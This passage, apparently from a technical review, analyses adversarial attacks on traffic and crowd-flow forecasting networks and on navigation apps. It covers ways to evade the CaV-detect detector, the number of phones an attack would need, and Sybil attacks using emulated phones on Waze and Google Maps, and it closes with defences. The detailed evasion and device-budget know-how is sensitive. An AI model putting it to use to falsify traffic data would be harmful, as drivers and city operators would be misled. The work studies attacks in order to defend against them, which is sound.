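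The preprint's formula for the validity score introduces another weakness. For each cell, the detector computes how far the inflow exceeds the neighbours' outflow and how far the outflow exceeds the neighbours' inflow. Either excess should be enough to reject the map, but the formula adds the two values before testing whether the result is positive. When the attacker reports an inflow of 8 for cell B, the inflow is 1 too high, while the outflow is 2 below its limit. The sum is $1-2=-1$, so the invalid map passes. If the software follows the printed formula, the detector in the experiments was more lenient than the two conditions it was meant to enforce.

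### Getting past the detector

Ali and colleagues first tested CaV-detect against attackers who did not know about it. The detector caught every input attacked with FGSM, iterative FGSM or PGD (a false acceptance rate of 0%) while rejecting at most 0.5% of normal inputs.

The consistency check rejected all of those inputs by itself, while the validity check let some through, though fewer as $\varepsilon$ grew. The perfect score therefore depends on the attacker contradicting their own earlier false counts, and on where they change the data. An attacker who alters the assembled input just before it enters the model will fail the consistency check unless they keep their false counts consistent from one input to the next. But if they alter each count when it first arrives, they will pass without extra effort, because the system stores the false count and copies it into every later input.

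An attacker who knows about the detector can add its two scores to the quantity the attack minimises. Ali and colleagues tried this with a weight of $10^{10}$ on the scores and found that the attacker could no longer change the forecast much. They attribute this to conflicting gradients but give no figures. A failed search of this kind is weak evidence of security, and their next attack succeeded by making the same problem easier to solve.

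That attack is adaptive in the full sense, because it changes the method as well as the objective. It uses a universal perturbation, a single set of changes that the attacker adds to every map at every time. An altered map then looks the same whenever it reappears, so the consistency score is zero and drops out of the problem. What remains is to minimise

$$L^*+\lambda\,\gamma_v,\qquad \lambda=10^{10},$$

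where $\gamma_v$ is the invalidity score. Because $\lambda$ is so large, any violation outweighs the pull of the target. An iterative attack moves towards the target until some cell breaks the validity condition, then corrects the counts involved and continues.

The adaptive attacks passed the detector with a false acceptance rate of roughly 80% to 100% in most cases. The exception was FGSM, whose rate fell to 0% against T-GCN and ST-ResNet at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Ali and colleagues again attribute this to the imprecision of one gradient over a long step. The form of the penalty may also contribute. A normal input is valid, so its invalidity score is zero and stays zero under very small changes, which makes the gradient of the penalty zero too. If FGSM starts from the unaltered input, the penalty therefore has no effect on its only step, however large $\lambda$ is. PGD takes several steps,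 and the penalty begins to affect them as soon as one breaks the validity condition.

An operator who counts alarms would notice an all-day attack even if the detector accepted 80% of the altered inputs. A system that forecasts every half-hour receives 48 inputs a day. If the detector rejects 0.5% of normal inputs, it raises a false alarm about once every four days, whereas the attack would set off about ten alarms a day. Acceptance rates close to 100% remove this warning. The CVPR attack, which Ali and colleagues designed to evade detection, was accepted more than 99.7% of the time.

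Repeating the same perturbation in every half-hour weakens the attack. In the example with cell B, adding 1 to both counts raises the forecast by $3-1=2$, half the gain of the inconsistent attack. But the consistency check requires only that a false count stay the same once submitted, so the perturbation can differ from one half-hour to the next. An attacker who cares only about the 9:30 forecast can report 4 instead of 5 at 9:00, leave that count in place, and report 7 instead of 6 at 9:30. The 9:30 forecast then rises by the full 4, and the counts pass the check. The 9:00 forecast moves the wrong way, but that may not matter to this attacker. The universal attacks therefore probably understate what a patient direct-input attacker can do.

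The networks' robustness ranking changed under adaptive attack. T-GCN was still the most robust, but ST-ResNet now matched or outperformed the MLP. One possible reason is that attacks on the MLP had broken the validity condition less often, so obeying it weakened them less. Ali and colleagues attribute the MLP's more valid perturbations to its simple, nearly linear structure, since multiplying a valid map by a constant leaves it valid.

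Making a network larger had no consistent effect on its robustness. The MLP was more robust with ten hidden layers than with three or five, but ST-ResNet became less robust with each added block. T-GCN was typically more robust with medium-sized internal messages than with small or large ones.

Against ST-ResNet with two blocks, at $\varepsilon=0.1$, adaptive PGD reduced the adversarial loss to about 100, while the two FGSM variants left it as high as 145. Scaled counts lie between 0 and 1, so these losses are presumably sums of squared errors over the 2,048 counts in a forecast map. If so, even PGD left the forecast far from the attacker's target map, with a typical error of $\sqrt{100/2048}\approx0.22$ per count, or 220 devices. The typical error for the FGSM variants was up to about 270 devices.

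### Related forecasters and other defences

*Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-Based Traffic Prediction Models* (2023) studies a weaker attacker on road-traffic forecasts, one who has no access to the model's weights and works through a small set of locations. The attack succeeded in four cities on three graph-based models, including T-GCN, so T-GCN is robust only relative to the other two networks that Ali and colleagues tested. The attack also worked on models defended by randomly leaving out units, locations or links, a common way to make a network depend less on any one of them.

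Even when CaV-detect rejects a false input, it cannot supply the forecast the city would have had without the attack. Adversarial training aims to keep forecasts usable despite false counts. *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training* (2023) tested a version of it on the 325-sensor road network that Zhang later used. When PGD altered the readings of randomly chosen sensors, the adversarially trained model's average error was about 69% lower than an undefended model's on that network and about 70% lower on another.

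Those gains do not extend to every kind of disturbance. *Multi-Grained Temporal-Spatial Graph Learning for Stable Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2025) compares adversarial changes with random noise and missing data. A model that combines traffic patterns at several scales in time and space resisted adversarial changes somewhat better than other models. Adding adversarial training made it slightly more resistant to noise but hardly affected its handling of missing data. More seriously, Zhang found that the same reinforced training gave almost no protection against false readings that obey the physics of traffic.

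## Crowd-flow prediction attacked with phones

An attacker who carries phones has to make the city's counting system record false movements. Ali and colleagues assume that this attacker can read the forecasting model's weights and inputs, but can change the counts only by bringing phones to chosen cells of the map. The attacker still wants the forecast to match a whole target map.

The attack cannot lower counts and must apply the same perturbation in every half-hour. Every false arrival in a cell must also have a matching false departure from a nearby cell.

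The ban on lowering counts weakens the attack, because PGD often lowers them when it can. In a linear model whose weights are half positive and half negative, with similar sizes, an attacker who can only raise inputs gets about half the gain of one who can also lower them.

Using the same perturbation every half-hour also helps with timing. To alter all six maps behind a 9:00 forecast, the attacker must have had phones moving since 6:00, before most of the true counts existed, so being able to read inputs is of little use for choosing where the phones go. Ali and colleagues describe a perturbation that stays constant over the whole dataset, which would suit an attacker who has to move phones. However, their printed algorithm fits the perturbation to a single input, and by the time an attacker had seen that input, it would be too late to move phones for it.

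### How the CVPR attack works

CVPR stands for "consistent, valid and physically-realizable". Adaptive PGD lets arrivals and departures differ during its search but penalizes any mismatch. The CVPR attack instead calculates the departures from the arrivals, so they match from the start.

It has two sets of variables. The map $\delta_{\text{in}}$ holds the extra inflow for each of the 1,024 cells. The matrix $W$ holds 24 numbers for each cell, one for every neighbour up to two rows and two columns away, and these numbers determine where the extra arrivals come from. The share of cell $c$'s extra arrivals that come from its neighbour $d$ is

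$$s_{c,d}=\frac{\sigma(W_{c,d})}{\sum_{e\in A(c)}\sigma(W_{c,e})}.$$

Here $A(c)$ is the set of $c$'s neighbours, and $\sigma$ is presumably the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The shares for each cell are positive and add up to 1. A cell's extra outflow is the total it sends to all its neighbours:

$$\delta_{\text{out}}(d)=\sum_{c\in A(d)}s_{c,d}\,\delta_{\text{in}}(c).$$

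The attack then runs as follows:

1. Start with no extra inflow and with every entry of $W$ at $-5$, so that each neighbour has an equal share of 1/24.
2. Calculate $\delta_{\text{out}}$ from $\delta_{\text{in}}$ and $W$.
3. Add the same extra inflow and outflow to all six maps, run the model, and measure the squared distance between its forecast and the target map.
4. Compute the gradient of that distance for $\delta_{\text{in}}$ and $W$, and move every entry by $5\varepsilon/N$ in the direction that reduces the distance. $N$ is the number of steps.
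5. Bring any extra inflow outside the allowed range back to the nearest limit.
6. Return to step 2 until all $N$ steps are done.

An attacker who places phones should be limited to perturbations between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and Ali and colleagues do describe removing negative values. But their printed algorithm allows $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, a range that only an attacker who changes the model's input directly could use.

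To illustrate what $W$ does, suppose a two-by-two map has cells A, B, C and D, all neighbours of one another. The attacker wants six extra arrivals in B, three in D and none elsewhere during each half-hour.

| Destination | Extra inflow | $\sigma(W)$ for the other cells | Where the phones come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 6 | A 0.6, C 0.4, D 0.2 | 3 from A, 2 from C, 1 from D |
| D | 3 | A 0.5, B 0.5, C 0.5 | 1 each from A, B and C |

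The extra outflow is 4 from A, 1 from B, 3 from C and 1 from D. That makes nine departures for nine arrivals.

If the original map passes the validity check and no count falls, the altered map also passes. The phones that arrive in B have all left B's neighbours, so the neighbours' total outflow rises by at least as much as B's inflow. The same holds for B's outflow and its neighbours' total inflow. The argument can fail for a direct-input attacker who uses negative changes, because reducing one cell's inflow also reduces its neighbours' outflow, which another cell may need to pass the check.

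Ali and colleagues also ran CVPR as a direct-input attack. With no detector to evade, it was the weakest of the four attacks they compared, as expected, since it has the least freedom. When the other attacks also had to satisfy the detector, CVPR clearly outperformed adaptive PGD on T-GCN, and the two were about equal on ST-ResNet with two blocks. At $\varepsilon=0.05$, CVPR also approached the target faster than the other attacks on all three networks. They attribute this to CVPR's built-in matching, so its search needs no penalties.

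Another direct-input test measured how far the attacks could raise the forecast inflow. CVPR typically raised it most, and had more effect where the original forecast was low. An attacker may therefore find it easier to fake a crowd in a quiet district than to exaggerate one in a busy district. But the attacked forecasts generally kept the geographical pattern of the originals or reversed it, so the attacker may have little choice about where a false crowd appears.

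The step size in the printed algorithm lets $W$ change very little. $N$ steps of $5\varepsilon/N$ can move an entry by at most $5\varepsilon$, which is 0.5 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. Every entry then stays between $-5.5$ and $-4.5$, where the largest value of $\sigma$ is only about 2.7 times the smallest. A cell can therefore draw at most about 10% of its extra arrivals from any one neighbour, compared with 4% under an even split. Carrying a bag of phones from one cell to the next would require a share of 100%. The attack therefore can't produce that plan, and instead has phones converging on each chosen cell from all 24 cells around it. Larger steps for $W$ would remove the problem.

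### Phones have to keep moving

Ali and colleagues define inflow and outflow to include only devices that cross between adjacent cells, so a phone that stays in one cell all day adds nothing to either. An attacker therefore can't change the flows by leaving phones hidden around the city, because each unit of the perturbation requires a phone to move from one cell to an adjacent one.

This undermines their argument that repeating one perturbation saves the attacker from continually moving phones. The argument would hold if the model counted the phones present in each cell. But a constant flow of 100 extra arrivals takes 100 border crossings every half-hour, just as a changing flow with the same average would. Repetition makes the routes easier to plan but doesn't reduce the number of journeys.

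The consistency check doesn't require it either. In the earlier example with cell B, one extra arrival in each half-hour raises the forecast by 2, while a carrier who brings the phone only in the last half-hour raises it by 3 and still passes the check.

Switching phones on and off probably can't replace moving them. A phone switched on inside a cell has not come from an adjacent cell, so it is not an arrival under the definition above. Real counting software might ignore the phone until it moves, or might compare its position with the last one recorded. In the second case, a phone switched off in A and back on in B would count as a journey, but someone would still have to carry it there.

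The attacker could switch phones off to bring them back unrecorded, if the software ignores phones that reappear. The CVPR attack needs some way of handling return journeys because it doesn't balance each cell's arrivals and departures. In the two-by-two example, B gains five more phones than it loses every half-hour, and D gains two more. A loses four and C loses three, and neither receives any. Nine phones are enough for the nine journeys of the first half-hour, but not for repeating them every half-hour. Over the three hours that the model reads, 24 phones leave A and 18 leave C, so the attacker needs at least 42 phones or a way to bring some back unrecorded.

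A plan that a fixed set of phones can repeat indefinitely has to satisfy one more condition:

$$\delta_{\text{in}}(c)=\delta_{\text{out}}(c)\quad\text{for every cell } c.$$

In the simplest such plan, two equal groups of phones swap places between neighbouring cells every half-hour. This plan is also less flexible, because the attacker can no longer raise a cell's inflow without raising its outflow by the same amount. If the forecast rises with arrivals in that cell and falls with departures from it, the two effects partly cancel.

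### From ε to phones

On the model's scale, one phone that crosses from one cell into another adds 0.001 to the outflow of the cell it leaves and 0.001 to the inflow of the cell it enters. To raise the inflow of all 1,024 cells by $\varepsilon=0.1$, or 100 movements each, the attacker needs

$$1{,}024\times100=102{,}400$$

movements across the city every half-hour, or 614,400 over three hours. The same journeys also supply the matching outflow.

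If each phone makes one journey per half-hour, the budgets that Ali and colleagues tested buy the following changes.

| Phones | Added to every cell's inflow, if spread evenly | Cells that can each receive 100 phones |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0005 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 0.005 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 100 |
| 15,000 | 0.015 | 150 |

If 15,000 phones were spread evenly, they would change each cell's scaled value by just over 0.01, the smallest bound in the direct-input tests. But an attacker could concentrate them in 15 empty cells and raise the inflow of each from 0 to 1,000, the top of the model's scale. With only 500 phones, an attacker could raise one cell's scaled inflow by 0.5, five times the largest change that the main direct-input tests allowed.

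How much the attacker gains by concentrating the phones depends on what they want to change. Suppose they want to raise a single number, the forecast inflow at the central station. Let $g_{\text{in}}(d)$ and $g_{\text{out}}(c)$ be the gradients of that number for the inflow of cell $d$ and the outflow of cell $c$, added up over the six maps. If the attacker repeats a journey from $c$ to $d$ in every half-hour, the forecast changes by about

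$$0.001\,\big(g_{\text{in}}(d)+g_{\text{out}}(c)\big).$$

While this approximation holds, the attacker does best by making every journey between the pair of neighbouring cells with the highest total. If the phones have to return to their starting cell, the attacker compares round trips instead. Once the response flattens or a count reaches 1,000, the next-best pair becomes worth using.

PGD and CVPR don't search this way. Both use only the sign of the gradient, so they change important and unimportant cells by equal steps. That is sensible when the only limit is on the change to each cell, but it wastes phones when their total number is limited. In the four-input model, 20 devices gain 0.47 when spread evenly over the three useful inputs and 0.8 when all placed on input 1. The waste could be much greater on a city map, which has 1,024 cells, most of them probably unimportant to the forecast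 for one station.

An attacker can also use far fewer phones than movements. A car that averages 20 kilometres an hour travels ten kilometres in half an hour and can cross about ten borders between the kilometre-wide cells. At that rate, 10,240 phones would produce all 102,400 movements, and each car could carry many phones. A handcart with 99 phones, like the one that once produced a false traffic jam on a navigation service, would add 0.099 to a cell's inflow on its first crossing.

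Someone who stayed close to a border could raise the counts further if the system counts every crossing. If the person pulled the cart across and back ten times in half an hour, each of the two cells would record 990 arrivals, almost the top of the scale. If the system counts each device only once per half-hour, the figure stays at 99. Inflow is defined as the total number of devices entering a cell, which could mean either. Frequent crossings would also go unrecorded if the phones reported their positions only every few minutes.

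### The device-budget experiment

Ali and colleagues compared PGD and CVPR on all three networks with the budgets in the table, from 500 to 15,000 devices. Each attack could query the model at most 20 times. They simulated the attacks on the taxi data, without anyone carrying phones.

With the smaller budgets, PGD consistently did better than CVPR on all three networks. Ali and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that PGD gained from breaking a rule that CVPR obeyed, although its perturbations were less valid and the detector rejected more of them. The second is that CVPR's matching of departures to arrivals restricts its search, which they think hurts an attacker with few devices more than one with many.

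The paper concludes that a physical attacker would find it considerably harder than a direct-input attacker to produce the target forecast. The preprint's introduction makes the stronger claim that the attack needs "an impractically large number of adversarially controlled devices", particularly when CaV-detect is in use.

The detector would probably not stop an attacker who uses real phones. A phone that moves from A to B adds one departure to A and one arrival to B. Each count that rises has a matching rise among its neighbours, so a map that was valid before stays valid. The map also passes the consistency check, because nobody has edited a stored count. The detector could still raise an occasional false alarm, for instance when a fast car crosses more than two cells between position reports, but ordinary traffic would set off the same alarms.

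When the detector rejects one of PGD's "physical" perturbations, probably no movement of phones could have produced those counts. The acceptance rate in this experiment is therefore better understood as a rough test of whether an attack is physically possible than as a measure of how well the detector catches people carrying phones. PGD's advantage with small budgets came partly from perturbations that fail this test. The validity check also accepts some impossible maps, so passing it doesn't prove that an attack is possible.

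The limit of 20 queries makes little sense for an attacker who has the model's weights and can run a private copy as often as they like. Ali and colleagues take the idea of a query limit from earlier work on black-box attacks, where the attacker has to send each query to the deployed system. The limit also makes the results hard to compare with their direct-input tests, in which PGD and CVPR took 500 steps. An attacker with few devices and 20 queries might do badly because of the devices, the queries or both. Two more runs would help separate the causes: one with the device limit and 500 steps, and one with 20 steps and no device limit.

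The preprint contains no formula that connects the device budget to the perturbation. In the name PGD-$(b_d,20)$, the budget $b_d$ replaces the $\varepsilon$ used in the direct-input tests. If the attacker divides 15,000 phones among all the cells, each cell can change by about 0.015. But if the software applied the budget to every cell separately, 500 phones would allow a change of 0.5 in every cell, and 1,000 or more would allow every count to rise to the top of the scale. An attacker with a nominal budget of 1,000 phones could then use more than a million movements per half-hour.

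That mistake would explain why the adversarial losses were lower here than in the direct-input tests. Ali and colleagues attribute the low losses to the small numbers of queries and devices, but an attacker limited to 0.015 per cell and 20 steps should have ended further from the target than one with 0.1 and 500 steps. Other explanations are possible, such as a different target map or a plotted measure that does not follow the formula.

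The inconsistent reading of the loss also makes the comparison between PGD and CVPR unclear. Ali and colleagues write that PGD outperformed CVPR in adversarial loss, without giving the values in the text. They attribute this to PGD's greater freedom, which suggests that PGD came closer to the target and had the lower loss. In the same discussion, however, they treat lower losses as a sign of weaker attacks.

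The paper also leaves unclear whether the experiment ruled out negative changes. The text describes a physical attacker, but the caption of the results figure labels the attacker as digital, and the CVPR algorithm as printed permits negative inflows. Only three of the five device budgets listed in the section on experimental settings (1,000, 3,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000) match those in the experiment.

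All these problems are in the 2023 preprint. Ali and colleagues renamed the attack CVP in the journal version, but its abstract repeats the conclusion.

### How many phones would be impractical?

Ali and colleagues do not say how many phones the attack would need or how many they would consider practical. For a target map that covers the whole city, arithmetic alone makes their conclusion plausible. Raising every cell's inflow by 0.1 would take about 10,000 phones even if each crossed ten borders in half an hour, and the vehicles would have to cover roughly 1,000 square kilometres without a break. The attack might still not fully produce the target map, since PGD failed to do so for two invented maps even with control of every input.

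But few attackers would need to control the whole map. Someone who wants the city to close one station needs only one high number in the forecast and may not care about the rest. The adversarial loss measures that goal poorly because it sums the errors over all 2,048 numbers in the forecast. An attack could raise the station's number as much as the attacker wanted and barely change the total.

An attacker could split 1,000 phones into two groups of 500 that swap places between two neighbouring cells every half-hour. This would raise the inflow and outflow of both cells by 0.5, provided the counts have room to rise. It would change four numbers in each map, or 24 of the model's 12,288 inputs over three hours. At 100 phones per vehicle, the attacker would need ten vehicles. This is expensive and conspicuous, but it takes far fewer than 102,400 movements, and a smaller change would need fewer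 phones.

The published experiment doesn't show whether such a plan would move the station's forecast far enough. The networks learned from maps that mostly look alike, so a sudden exchange of 1,000 phones between two cells could cause a large error or hardly any response. Gradients at a normal input don't reliably predict the effect of a change that large. An experimenter would have to run the altered maps through the model and record the change in the station's forecast.

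A better search would choose the journeys themselves. Let $m_{cd}$ be the number of phones that travel from cell $c$ to its neighbour $d$ in each half-hour, with at most one journey per phone. The attacker can choose any whole numbers that satisfy

$$m_{cd}\ge0,\qquad \sum_{c,d}m_{cd}\le K,\qquad \sum_{c}m_{cd}=\sum_{c}m_{dc}\ \text{ for every cell } d.$$

Here $K$ is the device budget, and the last condition keeps the number of phones in each cell constant. People could carry out any solution if they could travel between the chosen cells in time.

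CVPR is already close to this. Multiplying its extra inflow for a cell by 1,000 and by a neighbour's share gives the number of phones that should travel from that neighbour. It lacks a clear limit on the total, the balance condition and whole numbers. If it spread 15,000 journeys evenly over the map, each cell would receive about 15 phones from 24 neighbours, or 0.6 of a phone from each. None of the printed steps rounds these fractions.

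The counts in the experiment come from taxis, so a bag of ordinary phones would not have appeared in them. A city that counted every phone would record much larger flows, and its engineers would presumably divide them by a larger number. If they divided by 10,000 instead of 1,000, each of the attacker's phones would have a tenth of the effect, and the exchange between two cells would need 10,000 phones to produce the same change.

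## Real and emulated phones against navigation services

Navigation services such as Google Maps and Waze estimate traffic from the positions and speeds that their users' phones report. Ali and colleagues only simulated their moving phones, but others have tried to create false traffic on live services.

Simon Weckert, a Berlin artist, made the best-known attempt and published a video of it in February 2020. He loaded 99 phones into a handcart, and a small group wheeled it slowly through the city, including past Google's office. Google Maps changed the streets from green to red, its colour for congestion, although they had no traffic.

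Each phone had its own SIM card and Google account and ran Google Maps in navigation mode. Weckert told Android Authority (*One year, 99 phones*, 2020) that it took him more than a year to arrange enough phones for a single day. No manufacturer or shop would take part, and he couldn't afford to buy 99 phones even second-hand. He borrowed some from friends, together with their accounts and SIM cards, and rented the rest from firms that supply conferences and businesses.

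Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020) reports two limits to the trick. The map showed no jam when the cart stood still, and it showed the street as normal again as soon as a vehicle passed at normal speed. If Weckert's account is right, Google's software was not simply averaging speeds, because 99 phones at 4 km/h and one car at 50 km/h average only about 4.5 km/h. It may have treated phones that moved together as one vehicle, or taken them for pedestrians once a car had driven past.

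Weckert's demonstration is good evidence that real phones can produce a false jam without sending false data. The phones reported their true positions and speeds, and Google's only mistake was to infer that they were in cars. The demonstration is weak as a measurement because Weckert did no test runs and didn't vary the number of phones. He also kept the date secret to protect the borrowed accounts, so nobody can check the video against other traffic records. The street turned red on Google Maps, but that doesn't prove the service rerouted any drivers. Weckert had no access to Google's model and optimised nothing, so he was a placed-device attacker without white-box knowledge.

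Google did not dispute the result. It replied that it loved seeing creative uses of its maps, "whether via car or cart or camel", and joked that it could tell cars from motorcycles in some regions but had not yet worked out wagons. According to Android Authority, other people have since repeated the trick, in one case with only 20 phones.

### Emulated phones on Waze

Researchers at the Technion in Haifa created a false traffic jam in Waze without using any real phones. For *Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014), Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues ran 15 emulated phones on one 16-core machine. An emulated phone is software that appears to a service as a real phone, and an attack that uses many of them is called a Sybil attack. Each emulated phone ran the ordinary Waze app and gave it false positions on the Technion campus.

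Like Weckert's cart, the emulated phones had no effect while they stood still. Slow driving didn't work at first either, apparently because Waze compared current speeds with a road's usual speed and the campus was already a slow zone. A jam appeared only after the emulated drivers had made the road look faster than it was. Waze then showed the road in red with an average speed of 8 km/h, and the jam stayed on the map for about 20 minutes after the emulated drivers stopped. Waze's recommended route changed from a 1.5 km route taking 3 minutes to a 1.6 km route taking 4 minutes.

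The attack probably needed fewer than fifteen devices. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2016) found that one emulated car could always make Waze show a jam on a road with no other Waze users. They tested this on three roads in Texas and then on 18 others in five US states and British Columbia. Waze marked the road red when the reported speed fell below 40 mph on a highway, 20 mph on a local road or 15 mph on a residential street.

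On a busy road the attacker has to outvote real drivers. To find out how Waze combines conflicting reports, Wang and colleagues sent groups of slow and fast emulated cars past the same point. The formula they inferred simplifies to

$$v_{\text{shown}}=(1-q^2)\,v_{\text{majority}}+q^2\,v_{\text{minority}},$$

where $q$ is the smaller group's share of the cars. Because $q$ is at most one half, the smaller group never has more than a quarter of the weight.

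If ten real drivers travel along a highway at 65 mph while an attacker's nine emulated cars report 10 mph, Waze would show about 53 mph and no jam. An ordinary average would fall to 39 mph, just below the jam threshold of 40. With eleven emulated cars, Waze would show about 22 mph. Waze's formula therefore limits the attack's effect while real drivers are the majority, but lowers the displayed speed more than an average would once emulated cars outnumber them.

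Wang and colleagues also emulated the "real" drivers in these tests. They ran the tests on empty roads in the early hours and stopped if a real user came near. Their formula describes Waze as it was about ten years ago.

Three slow emulated cars kept a false jam on the map for 50 minutes while two fast ones drove through it. In another test, a single server ran 1,000 emulated cars using 2% of its processor and 11% of its memory, and the jam remained until the hour-long test ended. Waze rerouted a driver once a detour's estimated time was shorter than the jammed route's. The false jams did not spread to Google Maps, which uses some of Waze's data, but false accident reports did.

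### How many fake cars divert real drivers

Eryonucu and Papadimitratos later attacked Google Maps itself, in *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps or How to Forge the Image of City Life* (2022). *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) reports that such attacks misled both Google Maps and Waze about traffic in places where the attacker had no devices. None of these studies measured the harm to other drivers, since that would have meant diverting people on real journeys.

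Söderhäll and colleagues therefore simulated a day's traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles. Half of them used a navigation service that the researchers had built. The service averages the speeds reported on each road over the previous five minutes and recommends the fastest route.

A little algebra gives the number of fake cars such a service can withstand. Suppose the usual road has length $L$ and the best alternative takes time $D$. The service switches to the alternative when the estimated speed on the usual road falls below $v^*=L/D$. If $m$ real users are on the road at speed $v_r$, and the fake cars report a lower speed $v_f<v^*$, the attacker needs

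$$n>m\,\frac{v_r-v^*}{v^*-v_f}$$

fake cars. Take a road one kilometre long that 100 users an hour drive at 50 km/h. Each spends 72 seconds on it, so on average only two are there at once. If the alternative takes two minutes, $v^*$ is 30 km/h, and two fake cars that report 5 km/h are enough. If it takes six minutes, $v^*$ is 10 km/h and the attacker needs 17. On an empty road, one slow fake car is enough.

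In the simulation, too, the attacker needed more fake cars on roads with real users. On three empty roads, one fake car diverted a chosen driver, provided that the fake car was slow enough. On three target roads with real users, the attacker needed 4, 6 and 12 fake cars.

To divert many drivers, Söderhäll and colleagues targeted roads that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places. Anyone can identify these roads from a public map. They excluded highways that drivers could not avoid. Across 54 attacks, with 14 to 151 fake cars active at once, the fake cars made up about 3% of the service's users but 76% of those on the targeted roads. An attacker therefore needs only a small share of the city's users, but usually a large majority of those on a few roads.

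On average, diverted drivers took 20% longer over the part of the journey where their route changed. If that part normally took 10 minutes of a half-hour trip, the driver would arrive two minutes late. In some morning attacks, diverted drivers lost less time to traffic than before. The simulated service had no defences and no record of normal traffic, either of which might have made the attacks harder.

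### Between the street and the database

An emulated phone has one account and reports one position and one speed at a time, without being on the street. Unlike a direct-input attacker, its owner can't edit the service's data, for example by deleting a real driver's report or changing one that is already stored. In the notation of the first section, the arrangement $p$ is now a set of messages, and the service's rules limit which arrangements are possible, instead of distance, traffic and the size of a handcart.

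Emulated phones can also report any speed, so an attacker might use them to make a jammed road look clear and send more drivers into it. A handcart of real phones can only make a clear road look jammed, because nobody can push it through a real jam at 50 km/h. Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020) described this threat in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* but did not test it. The Haifa experiment offers some evidence that the attack could work, because Waze accepted reports of fast driving on a slow campus road.

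Emulated phones also let their owner read some of the input. Waze showed its users where others nearby were driving, and Wang and colleagues used emulated phones to follow their own test device. They captured 16 of the 18 positions it reported on a drive through Los Angeles and 19 of 20 on a highway. An attacker could use the same feature to count the real drivers on a road and work out how many fake ones to send. In 2016 Waze stopped collecting positions from people who were not driving, but active drivers remained visible.

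| | Real phones in a handcart | Emulated phones |
|---|---|---|
| Most used in one test | 99 | 1,000 |
| Preparation | Over a year to borrow and rent phones | 1,000 accounts registered in a day |
| Attacker's location | On the street | Anywhere |
| Reported speed | The cart's | Any |
| Skill, as Raponi and colleagues rate it | Low | High |
| Cost, as Raponi and colleagues rate it | High | Moderate |

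The cost ratings are judgements made without price data, but the experiments suggest the difference in cost is large. Based on memory use, two servers like the one that ran 1,000 emulated cars could run 15,000, the largest budget in the crowd-flow experiment. Most of the expense is in developing the first working program, and each additional emulated phone costs almost nothing.

Fake vehicles are easier to trace when they communicate by radio. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) covers cars that send messages directly to one another, and assumes that all of an attacker's fake cars transmit through a single radio chip. A navigation service, which receives its reports over the internet, can instead look for many users behind a few internet addresses. This check would have exposed the Haifa attack, but Ben Sinai and colleagues expect a skilled attacker to get round it at some extra cost.

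### Physical encounters as proof that a phone exists

Wang and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on something software can't do, which is to pass another phone on the road. It works as follows:

1. When two phones appear to be close together, the service tells one of them to broadcast a random code as the name of a Wi-Fi network.
2. The other phone reports the code it receives. If the code is right, the service records an encounter between the two.
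3. Over time the encounters form a network, in which the link between phones $u$ and $v$ has a weight $w_{uv}$ equal to the number of times they have met.
4. The service gives some trust to a few Wi-Fi access points at known places, such as hotels, and lets it spread to the phones that have connected there and on through the network.
5. After a few rounds it divides each phone's trust by the total weight of its links, and treats the phones with the lowest scores as suspect.

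In each round, every phone shares out its trust in proportion to its links, so phone $v$ receives

$$t_{k+1}(v)=\sum_u t_k(u)\,\frac{w_{uv}}{\sum_x w_{ux}}.$$

An attacker can fake any number of encounters between emulated phones, but trust can reach them only through a real phone that has recorded encounters with other people's phones. If 5 of the 50 encounters recorded by a driver's phone were with the attacker's phone, the driver's phone passes a tenth of its trust to the attacker's. The attacker's phone must then divide that trust among all the emulated phones linked to it.

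Wang and colleagues tested the Wi-Fi step with two phones in two cars. In highway traffic at about 65 mph, the second phone read the code 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

The detection step was tested only on a simulated network of 10,000 real users. The test measured the probability that a randomly chosen emulated phone scores lower than a randomly chosen real one, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. An attacker with 1,000 emulated phones and one real phone could not bring this probability below 0.983, even after 50,000 encounters with real users. Reducing it to 0.5 took at least 500 real phones, one for every two emulated ones, and the attacker would have to drive all 500 around to meet people. With 3,000 emulated phones, keeping the probability below 0.75 took 60,000 encounters spread over 500 real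 phones.

Small groups were harder to detect. With 20 emulated phones behind one real phone, the measure was 0.90, so on average about 1,000 of the 10,000 real users scored lower than an emulated phone. The service would have to distrust about as many honest users to catch a typical emulated phone in such a group. Yet the attacks on single drivers in Ingolstadt needed no more than 12 fake cars. The defence therefore works best against large attacks and may do little against someone who wants to close one quiet road.

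The encounters show that a phone exists, but not that it is at the position it now reports. Weckert's borrowed phones would probably have passed, since their owners had carried them around the city for months. An attacker could also build up trust with real phones and later report false positions from home. It is also possible to make a phone calculate the wrong position without its owner's help. Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) did so for less than $50, partly with false Wi-Fi signals, in *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services*.

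Ben Sinai and colleagues suggested that the service compare each reported position with the mobile-network antenna that carried the report. An attacker would then have to buy SIM cards and equipment and, once again, put them near the target road. Wang and colleagues' encounter-based defense would make large numbers of devices expensive again, while the antenna check would also tie them to a place. However, the antenna check depends on the phone companies, which might charge for it.

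Söderhäll and colleagues knew of no commercial navigation service that had adopted any such defence by 2025. Research on these defences continues. In 2024, *Detecting Mobile Crowdsensing Sybil Attackers via Presence Verification*, by Eryonucu and Papadimitratos, proposed that devices help verify one another's positions. Eryonucu's *ARGUS* aims to stop fake devices when they register.

None of these checks would expose a handcart full of real phones, because the phones really are at the locations they report. The service needs evidence about cars to detect this attack. Raponi and colleagues suggest comparing the phones' reports with roadside equipment such as axle counters, which would have recorded no traffic around Weckert's cart. They add that this fails if an attacker tampers with the roadside equipment too.

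## A few road sensors against traffic forecasts

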